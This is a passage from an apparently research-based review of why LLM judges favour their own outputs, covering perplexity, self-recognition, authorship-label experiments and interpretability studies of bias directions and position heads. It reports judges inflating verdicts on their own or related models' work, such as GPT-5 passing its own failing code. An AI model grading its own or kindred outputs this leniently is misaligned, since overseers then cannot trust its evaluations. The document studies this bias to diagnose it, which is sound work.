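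### Search systems and low-perplexity documents

Researchers have varied perplexity more directly in studies of search. A neural retriever turns a query and a document into vectors and scores the document by how well the vectors match. Many rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning, and machine-written text usually has lower perplexity.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and retrievers gave it higher relevance scores. People who checked the rewrites found only small differences in quality.

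Because small changes in meaning could still matter, they also estimated the effect with an instrumental variable. The idea is to use only the variation in perplexity that comes from whether a human or a model wrote the document. With only two kinds of source, the estimate is essentially

effect of perplexity = difference in relevance score / difference in perplexity

where both differences are between machine-written and human-written versions. Across six retrievers and three collections of documents, the effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 cases. Wang, Dai and colleagues describe it as relatively weak.

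The method relies on the strong assumption that the source affects relevance scores only through perplexity. A model that rewrites a document may also make it clearer or use more standard terms, and the formula would count any benefit from those changes as an effect of perplexity. The temperature experiment is more convincing on this point because a model wrote all the versions.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) challenges the perplexity account by following retrievers through training. The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, on scientific claims and general questions. Positive scores mean it favours human-written documents, and negative scores mean it favours machine-written ones.

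| Contriever's training | Scientific claims | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before supervised training | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Standard search data (MS MARCO) | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human-written documents from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine-rewritten documents from the same collection | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The same retriever could favour either kind of text depending on its training data, so a general preference for predictable text can't be the whole explanation. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder by attaching a part that predicts words. If perplexity determined the ranking, the more predictable version of a document should usually score higher. On the scientific claims, this happened in 42.2% of pairs before supervised training and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. However, the attached part came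 from a different training stage, so these perplexities may be unreliable.

Neither study gives much evidence about the size of any effect in judges. Retrievers score documents by comparing vectors, while a judge reads instructions and can check an answer's claims before choosing. The temperature experiment makes it plausible that a model trained to assess text can learn to prefer predictable wording. Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that judge training could strengthen, remove or reverse that preference.

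The search experiments also suggest how to test judges. Researchers could write several paraphrases of the same answer, measure each one's perplexity under two judges, and keep the pairs where the judges find different versions more predictable. If each judge favoured the version it found more predictable, a general difference in quality couldn't explain the result, because both judges would have read the same two texts.

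## Do judges favour their own text because they recognise it?

A judge usually finds its own answers predictable, but it may also be able to tell that it wrote them. According to the self-recognition explanation, a judge overrates its own answers (self-preference) because it recognises them as its own. Recognition here means that a model can tell its own output from other text more often than chance, which doesn't require self-awareness.

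### Five explanations and their predictions

Familiarity and self-recognition also compete with three other explanations. Each makes a prediction that the rest don't make, or make only with extra assumptions.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | At equal quality, the judge favours the more predictable text even when it attributes that text to another model. |
| Self-recognition | Changing the author to whom the judge attributes a text changes the verdict, although the text stays the same. |
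| Shared training or style | The judge favours models with similar training about as much as it favours itself. |
| Agreement | The judge favours any answer that reaches its own conclusion, whoever wrote it and however it is worded. |
| Better quality | Answer keys and independent raters favour the judge's answers just as much as the judge does. |

The explanations can also combine. A judge might use predictability as a clue to authorship, in which case familiarity would cause self-preference through recognition. Shared training could act through any of the other mechanisms, because models trained on similar data tend to write alike, make the same mistakes and value the same things.

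### Training models to recognise themselves

The recognition explanation goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better. A model's recognition score is the average probability that it chose its own summary on the first question, taken over both orders of the two summaries. Its preference score is the same average for the second question.

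Before extra training, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at picking out its own summaries, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from those written by people. When two models judged each other's summaries, their preference scores added up to more than 1. If both had applied only the same standard of quality, the scores would have added up to 1, because one model's gain would have been the other's loss. Quality alone therefore can't explain the result, although a difference in taste could.

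Panickssery and colleagues then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference scores rose roughly linearly with recognition scores, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, which received an average score of 0.46. This suggests that the fine-tuned models did not favour their own summaries because fine-tuning had improved them. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks as controls: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as the others.

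This control is weaker than it looks, because a change in position bias can move both scores together. Suppose a model favours its own summary by 1 in log-odds on both questions, and whichever summary comes first by 4. Averaged over both orders, its probability of choosing its own summary is (σ(5) + σ(−3))/2, or 0.52. Training that removes only the position bias raises both scores to σ(1), or 0.73. Training the model always to answer "1" pushes both scores back towards 0.5. The models in this study had a lot of position bias that training could remove, since reversing the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's.

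Fine-tuning may also have simply taught the models to give the number of their own summary, even when asked about quality, because the recognition and quality questions both ask for a "1" or a "2". Panickssery and colleagues say their results support the causal claim but do not fully validate it.

### Criteria that a program can check

Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a judge has overrated one. Pombal and colleagues avoided this by having twelve models judge one another's outputs against yes/no criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the criteria are formal instructions such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they are 5,685 hidden tests of the code.

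The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own outputs / average rate for models from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is lenient towards everyone also gets 1. The numerator of the family ratio includes the judge's relatives but not the judge itself. The table gives the results for LiveCodeBench.

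| Judge | Wrong passes, own code | Wrong passes, other families | Self-preference ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.27 |
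| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it almost never passes other families' failing code. The quality of its code could also play a part, since a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, on only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass it as Qwen 3 235B's. Test difficulty can't explain these gaps, though GPT-5's errors may still be subtler.

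Agreement is harder to rule out as the reason judges favour their own text. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it judges the code, and so find nothing wrong. These experiments don't test for that.

Self-preference was much weaker on IFEval, where eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1 but only two were clearly above it. It was also weaker when judges checked criteria or gave a score than when they compared two answers directly. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 by default and 1.55 to 1.63 at its three set levels of reasoning effort, although its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

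For medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has more subjective criteria and no automatic check. They took the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, after correction for its general leniency. The two Llama judges scored their own answers more strictly than those of other models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

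Pombal and colleagues also recalculated the ratio for outputs with particular properties. The length columns cover all twelve judges, and the other columns cover the nine with public weights.

| Benchmark | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge recognised its output | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
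| LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 5.32 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

Self-preference grew with output length on two of the benchmarks, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among outputs that are equally predictable to the judge. In the lowest-perplexity quarter it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, both significantly above 1. But perplexity still varies within that quarter, and the judge's own outputs may be the most predictable ones in it. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. This result therefore weakens the claim that perplexity fully explains self-preference, but perplexity may still explain part of it.

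In the recognition columns, judges were more lenient towards outputs that they identified as their own, which seems to support the recognition explanation. But if recognition were the only cause, a judge should treat its unrecognised outputs like anyone else's, with a ratio of 1, and the ratios of 0.72 and 0.78 are clearly lower. A likely reason is that judges deny writing outputs in which they notice faults, so whether a judge identifies an output as its own depends partly on how good it thinks the output is.

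### How judges decide that a text is theirs

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of answers and asked either "Which response is your original output?" or which response was of higher quality. Across models, the rate of choosing their own answer was very similar for both questions. One rate accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of task.

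They also compared recognition with Elo scores, which rate models by human votes on a public leaderboard. In pairwise tests, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points the judge had over the other model. Judges recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other model was much weaker, but did worse than chance when it was stronger because they mistook its answer for their own.

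Quality doesn't explain all of this accuracy. The fitted accuracy against a rival with the same Elo score was above chance for 21 of 23 judge configurations, and clearly above chance for 17 of them. But two models with the same overall rating can differ in quality on a particular prompt, so quality may explain some of the remaining accuracy.

Judges can also use an answer's content as a clue to who wrote it. In Mahbub and Feng's multiple-choice comparisons, a judge can identify its own answer by solving the question again and seeing which option it picks. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63, but this would also be expected if judges claim and prefer whichever answer they agree with.

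Their rewording experiments have the same ambiguity, because recognition and self-preference both fell after the synonym edits and both rose after the judge paraphrased the competing answer.

Mahbub and Feng's results for four further judges are more useful for telling the explanations apart. The table shows how the synonyms affected accuracy when the judge's own answer was wrong, and how they affected overall recognition.

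| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong: before / after | Recognition: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% / 33.5% | 8.3% / 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% / 32.2% | 67.0% / 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% / 31.4% | 76.2% / 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% / 63.9% | 46.2% / 42.8% |

Before the synonym edit, Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answers over correct ones in 73% of its clear verdicts. It also improved the most after the edit, though its recognition rate barely changed. This kind of self-preference doesn't seem to require the judge to identify the text as its own, at least not in a way it can report.

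An experiment with code supports the same conclusion. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle code without changing what it did. In comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solutions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 22.7% to 54.5% after the restyling, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. The percentages suggest that these comparisons covered only about 22 problems, so the size of the change is uncertain.

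A model may respond differently to its own text even when it cannot report that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading various texts. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's, and the effect was strongest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests of explicit recognition, however, median accuracy was lower when the answers appeared as the assistant's earlier turns than when they appeared in the user's message.

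Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the implicit effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming token is. Implicit recognition may therefore be largely the same as familiarity, which would make the two explanations very hard to separate in ordinary judging. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that a model used a different mechanism when asked outright whether someone else had written the start of its answer. It compared the answer with the topic it had planned to write about.

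### Changing the author without changing the text

The recognition explanation predicts most clearly that a judge will rank the same text higher when it attributes that text to itself. St. Amand and colleagues tested this by training GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, then having it rank many models' answers by quality. Qwen's answers rose by an average of 1.14 places. After they trained Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

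The familiarity explanation doesn't predict this result. The models learned only to answer a question about authorship correctly, which shouldn't make the other model's text much more predictable to them, though the researchers didn't check this by measuring perplexity. The quality of the answers hadn't changed either.

But the models may have learned only to pick a certain kind of text, as in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. The effect was strongest after training on pairwise prompts, the format closest to judging. Ranking is a different task from answering "1" or "2", which makes a mere habit less plausible. A further control would be to train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If GPT-OSS then came to prefer that text as much as it had come to prefer its own, claiming authorship would not be what mattered. Training models to recognise their own text also didn't always make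 them rank themselves higher. It did for GPT-OSS and Qwen, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked itself lower under five of seven training conditions.

Source labels can change a text's stated author without any model training. Panickssery and colleagues added true or swapped labels to their summaries. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference for either model on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on both.

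*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges rated these selections from 1 to 7. Because the elements were already written, only the choice of elements could show which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

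Without labels, the judges' apparent self-preference disappeared after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. That estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, but the average effect was still not significant when all ten were included and self-preference was allowed to vary between them. This is some evidence against agreement, as well as familiarity, as an explanation for self-preference, because each judge was rating elements it had picked as the most useful.

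The researchers then matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one as "your own selection" or as from "another language model". The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, while the real author had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Most raised scores for selections labelled as their own and also lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

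The paper repeated the test with research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label again raised overall scores, by 0.2 points out of 10, but it lowered feasibility scores, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous.

These experiments show that telling a judge who wrote a text can by itself bias the verdict, which none of the other explanations predicts. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because judges normally see no labels and would have to work out the author themselves.

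### Judges that underrate their own answers

All the explanations so far must account for judges that rate their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. On deliberately difficult cases, this method matched human experts' groupings for 79.8% of pairs.

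The study's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline, which is the share in which it picks a designated answer when both answers come from other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three scored close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

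Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a consistent preference for either answer counts once out of two. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style or length it prefers, and a judge that prefers lists and writes lists would still get a positive score.

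So the positive scores fit any of the explanations except better quality. The negative scores are a problem for a simple version of familiarity, as was the result for oasst-pythia-12b in the study by Wataoka and colleagues. Recognition could either raise or lower a judge's scores for its own text, if some models have learned to be modest or strict about their own work, but then we can't predict self-preference from recognition without a further assumption about the model.

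Poor judging can also look like self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* measures self-preference as the win rate a model gives its own answers minus the win rate three strong judges give them. In comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored only 2.1%. But a model that chose winners at random would give itself about 50% of wins, so if the strong judges gave the smallest model 8%, it would score 42% without favouring its own text. According to *Self- and Other-Labels*, an earlier sanity check of self-preference measurements attributed almost 90% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about quality.

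### Relatives and shared training

Self-preference often extends to other models from the same family. In Pombal and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results, five of the twelve judges had a higher family ratio than self-preference ratio. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failing code than towards its own, although GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to find. Judges' ability to recognise their own text can't explain favouring related models unless they also recognise those models' text or can't distinguish it from their own.

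Judges can also favour models trained on data that the judges generated, an effect called preference leakage. Pombal and colleagues cite *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 study by Dawei Li and colleagues, for this finding. The bias therefore doesn't require the judge to have written the answers. But a model trained on the judge's text would tend to copy its style, opinions and mistakes. The judge might favour such answers because it finds them predictable, agrees with them or takes them for its own, and the finding alone doesn't show which.

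*Beyond the Surface* changed the training data instead, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Their self-preference scores were then only 2.1% and 1.1%. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of scores for the developers' own tuned versions, but both have a higher average. Shared training data may have given the models similar preferences, or may have made their answers so similar that each model had less basis for recognising or preferring its own.

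In one case, the paper's style rewriting cut the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7% to 7.2%. This result is equally ambiguous, because the rewriting changes style, predictability and clues to authorship at once.

Comparing when self-recognition and self-preference develop during training could be more informative. Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no implicit self-recognition in the base version of OLMo-3 32B. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Preference tuning with DPO extended it to text in the user's turn, where a judge normally reads the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. If recognition drives self-preference, judges should become more biased over these stages. *Beyond the Surface* found the opposite trend in Llama 3.1 8B, with a bias score of 25.6% for the base version and 0.2% for the tuned version.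 However, this is a different and much smaller model, and base models are often poor judges, which inflates the score. Nobody seems to have measured recognition and self-preference in the same model at each stage.

### Which results separate the explanations

The label experiments are the strongest evidence that attributed authorship affects judgements, because they hold familiarity, style, agreement and quality fixed. Mistral-Small provides the strongest evidence that self-preference doesn't require recognition, because it favoured its own wrong answers while rarely identifying its answers as its own. These results suggest that self-preference has more than one cause. GPT-5 was lenient towards its own failing code, so better quality probably doesn't fully explain self-preference, but agreement still could. The findings on leakage, family preference, style rewriting and the correlation between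 recognition and preference each fit at least three of the explanations.

Judges' ordinary mistakes about authorship would allow a better test. Judges sometimes mistake other models' answers for their own and their own for another model's, so researchers could compare all four combinations of real and attributed author at equal quality and perplexity. If attribution affects scores even when answers are unlabelled, answers that a judge wrongly identifies as its own should get the same bonus as those it correctly identifies as its own. Pombal and colleagues split only the judge's own outputs this way, which leaves out other models' outputs, the more informative half of the comparison.

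## What judges' internal activations reveal about bias

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing what a judge reads or how it was trained. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine and change its internal state while it judges.

### Four ways to examine a verdict

Suppose a judge compares two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" The first is just "Canberra". The second is a long, friendly paragraph that concludes it is Sydney, and the judge picks it. At the last token of the prompt, a middle layer produces a vector of activations, the numbers from which later layers compute the verdict. A real vector has thousands of entries, but imagine one with three:

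- L = 3, for how much longer the second answer is
- C = 2, for how strongly the model represents the first answer as correct
- T = 5, for how much the question is about geography

If the later layers compute the preference for the second answer as L − C, without using T, the preference is 3 − 2 = 1, so the judge picks the wrong answer.

| Method | What researchers do | Result in the example | What it can establish |
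|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to predict a property from the vector | The probe can read L, C and T | The information is present |
| Patching | Copy in the vector from another run, here one with a short second answer (L = 0) | The preference becomes −2 and the verdict flips | This layer and token carry something that can decide the verdict |
| Ablation | Remove one direction, or a whole component such as an attention head | Removing L flips the verdict, removing T does nothing | The verdict depends on the removed part |
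| Steering | Add a chosen direction to the vector | Adding 3 to L when both answers are short makes the wrong one win | Later layers respond to that direction |

A probe alone is weak evidence about a bias, since it can detect T as easily as L. But it can show that a judge's activations contained the information needed for a better verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar-adversarial, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Some of that accuracy came from length and other surface features, but the probes still reached 68.6% with the influence of nine such features removed, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

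Steering has a different weakness. Suppose the later layers also responded to T, but only above 20, a value it never reached in ordinary prompts. Adding 20 to T could then flip verdicts, although T had never affected one before. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore distinguish three claims: that information is decodable, that it can influence the verdict, and that the judge actually used it. They say they have shown only the first two.

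### Directions that move scores

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for directions that carry bias. Their judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, so the study doesn't cover position bias, and it doesn't test self-preference. It covers seven types of change to an answer:

- prestige: a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:"
- verbosity: slightly longer or shorter wording
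- bandwagon: a note that most reviewers liked or disliked the answer
- authority: an added citation, or "citation needed" marks
- sentiment: a scholarly or emotional tone
- refinement: a note that the answer was carefully revised, or is raw AI output
- diversity: a note about the author's social identity

The researchers applied these changes to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score them. Unfavourable changes lowered scores from every judge, while favourable ones had little effect on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 5.84 for unaltered answers, 5.24 for shortened ones and 6.00 for lengthened ones. It was 4.28 for answers with a note about disapproving reviewers, and even a note about approving reviewers lowered it from 5.84 to 5.38. Human raters judged the altered and original answers about equally good for the six types of change the researchers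 checked (all but prestige).

The study examined activations in three of its seven judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B). For each bias type and layer, it compared the activation vectors at the last token of the prompt for the original and altered answers. It estimated directions only from pairs in which the score had moved at least 2 points the expected way. Three estimators summarised the differences between the two vectors by their mean, geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or main axis of variation. Three others found the boundary that best separated the original answers from the most displaced altered ones. Estimates within each group were very similar (cosines of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical directions), but those from different groups agreed less well (0.55 to 0.65). About three to five directions per bias type captured the displacement in a late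 layer of Llama.

The steering results come from Llama. Xu and colleagues added each direction while the judge scored unaltered answers, using the highest strength that still gave valid scores and roughly kept the ranking of the answers. The table shows the average number of points scores had to move to turn the original distribution into the new one. As controls, they added random directions and directions estimated for other bias types at the same strength.

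| Bias whose effect they reproduced | Its own direction | Other biases' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shortened answer | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |
| "Raw AI output" | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| "Carefully revised" | 0.85 | not tested | 0.14 |

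Steering along random directions had between a sixth and an eleventh of the effect, so the results aren't just due to disturbing the model. Subtracting the direction while the judge scored altered answers also moved its scores 52 to 62% of the way back to the original scores in the three bias types tested, and 45 to 54% on pairs that weren't used to estimate the direction.

As a control, directions for other biases had about 40 to 45% of the effect of the right one, which suggests that part of each direction simply represents a lower score. This is likely because each direction was estimated from pairs in which the score fell, so it will partly point from high scores to low ones, whatever caused the fall. The strongest effects also fit this interpretation, since they came from the last two layers, where the vector is about to be converted into a score. But each direction worked better than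 its substitutes, so part of it is specific to its bias. Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to control biased scores, not that bias normally arises through them.

### Position heads and a length direction

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied two of the biases that the main explanations address. They intervened on 41 judges with public weights. Most were general chat models, and some were trained specifically to judge.

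Switching off the attention heads that mattered most for position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. This is good causal evidence that a small set of heads carries a large part of the bias. Around half or more of the bias remained, so it must depend on other heads or other parts of the model.

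For length, they trained a probe to predict the length difference from the activations, then removed the direction it used. Measured length bias changed from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges went from favouring longer answers to slightly favouring shorter ones, but their agreement with human labels stayed the same. Removing the judges' access to length therefore didn't make them rely on the better information that the probes had found.

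The same study gives a reason to distrust direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for finding the responsible components. This method measures how much each component's output contributes directly to the score of the winning verdict. It takes less computation than switching components off one at a time, but across the 41 judges its ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking by the effect of removal. It typically ranked layer 30 as the most important, while removal ranked layer 18 highest.

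Direct attribution can't detect 82% of the biased effect because that share was indirect, meaning that a component changed what later components did. More of this indirect effect passed through feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than through attention. A full account of position bias therefore also has to explain what feed-forward layers do with the information about order that they get from attention.

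### Where a judge forms its verdict

Patching can show roughly when a verdict forms. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that, in the median judge, the earliest layer where patching reliably flipped the verdict was 58% of the way through the model. When they applied the model's own output step to the activations, they could not read the verdict until 91% of the way through. The 58% is approximate because they tested only ten depths on a small sample of items.

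In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced this process in two judges of news summaries, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). They had GPT-4o insert one small error into a good summary, such as a misspelling, a wrong name or a negation. They then ran each judge on the faulty summary while copying in activations from its run on the good one, and measured how much this restored the good summary's rating.

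In both judges, early layers registered the error at the altered word. Attention in the middle layers then moved information about the error to the last token of the prompt, and feed-forward layers turned that information into a rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The study used only errors that changed the rating. These are real defects that a judge should penalise, so the findings describe ordinary judging, and a judge may not process a bias in the same way.

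In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked why the same model can give conflicting judgments when asked to answer in different formats. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The study covers five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and five tasks: grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, sentiment in reviews, and preferences between answers.

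For each task, the researchers estimated which connections between components mattered when the model gave a rating and when it gave a label. They call the connections common to both formats the Latent Evaluator, and those specific to one format the Task Formatters. The tasks mostly shared components in the middle-to-late layers. To check the estimates, they started from a run with the wrong rating and restored the most important connections. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all the difference in the rating.

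The evidence that this shared part is specific to judging is good but varies between models. Switching it off destroyed the models' judgments. In four of the five models, with one exception for Llama, doing so damaged answers to factual questions less than switching off an equally large random set did. But in Gemma 3 12B, it reduced accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% for random sets.

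Feldhus and colleagues tested this more directly by copying the shared part's activations from a run that gave a top rating into a run that would have answered "No". If the shared part holds a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B this happened in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth, but across the other four models only 3 of 19 results reached 50%. The researchers attribute the failures to Task Formatters that don't work with activations from another format. They acknowledge that the results would look the same if the shared part's activations themselves depended on the format, though other experiments, including steering along a single direction, favour their account.

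This study explains inconsistency between ratings and labels, but not position, length or familiarity effects, because its experiments didn't vary the order of the answers, padding or predictability. Its results do suggest that a length bias in the shared part should appear in every format, while one in a formatter should appear in only some. None of the studies discussed here has tested this.

### What a steerable direction leaves open

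Steering along a direction can change a verdict even if the direction represents only a feature and not a preference for it. In the Canberra example, L represents only the length difference. The preference comes from the later layers, which add L when computing their support for the second answer. A judge that penalised length would compute −L − C instead. It could have the same length direction, but steering along it would change verdicts the opposite way. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer judges that mark down padding could differ in this way.

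The length direction found by Mukherjee and Sitaram is of this kind because they trained the probe to predict length. Removing it hides length from the later layers, which should weaken a length bias whatever its cause. The directions in *Inside the Unfair Judge* are harder to interpret because they could combine the content of an added note, the judge's reaction to it and the lower score that follows.

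*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) describes a feature direction that stayed similar through training while its effect reversed. The study had OLMo-2 32B judge whether claims in social media posts were true, and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. A probe could tell the types of job apart almost perfectly at every stage of training. The direction separating lower-status from higher-status jobs had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 between the base model and later versions. Pushing the base model towards "lower-status job" made it more likely to answer "true", but the same push made the later versions more likely to answer "false".

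The effect is small (less than one percentage point), but it held on 400 new claims with predictions fixed in advance. The single direction also accounted for roughly all of the difference in the model's answers. Training therefore changed how the model used information it already had. Comparing the directions alone would have missed most of this change.

Even if a direction represented a true preference, it wouldn't show where that preference came from. Three judges could all add a length term, L, in their later layers for different reasons. One might have learned to do this from pretraining text in which careful explanations were long, another from raters who liked long answers, and the third from unbiased labels in which length happened to correlate with quality. Steering and ablation could give identical results in all three. Similarly, finding position heads doesn't show whether architecture,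 training data or both gave them their role.

### Comparing directions across training stages

Repeating the same measurements on saved versions of a model from each stage of training could narrow down the origin. For length, researchers would do three things at every stage:

1. estimate the direction that represents the length difference
2. compare it with the direction in the base model
3. steer along it by a typical amount and measure the change in the verdict

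If pretraining produced the bias, steering the base model's activations towards "the second answer is longer" should already make it favour that answer. If preference labels produced it, the effect should appear or grow during preference tuning, and a version tuned on length-balanced labels should not show it. Architecture is harder to test this way because every version has the same causal mask and position encoding. Testing it would require models with different architectures trained the same way.

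AlDahoul and Zaki ran the experiment closest to this one, comparing OLMo-2 32B after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with DPO and the final stage. The table shows the effect of the job direction in the deep layers, in the units of their statistical model. Positive values mean more doubt about lower-status posters.

| Stage | Effect of the direction |
|---|---|
| Base model | −0.009 |
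| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.005 |
| After DPO | +0.009 |
| Final model | +0.011 |

The reversal appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had seen any preference pairs, and preference tuning strengthened it. A second comparison suggests that the cause is the training recipe rather than the base model. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's chat model both start from Llama 3.1 70B, but only Tülu developed the doubt. OLMo-2, which has a different base but shares training data with Tülu, developed it too. Neither comparison shows which training examples are responsible.

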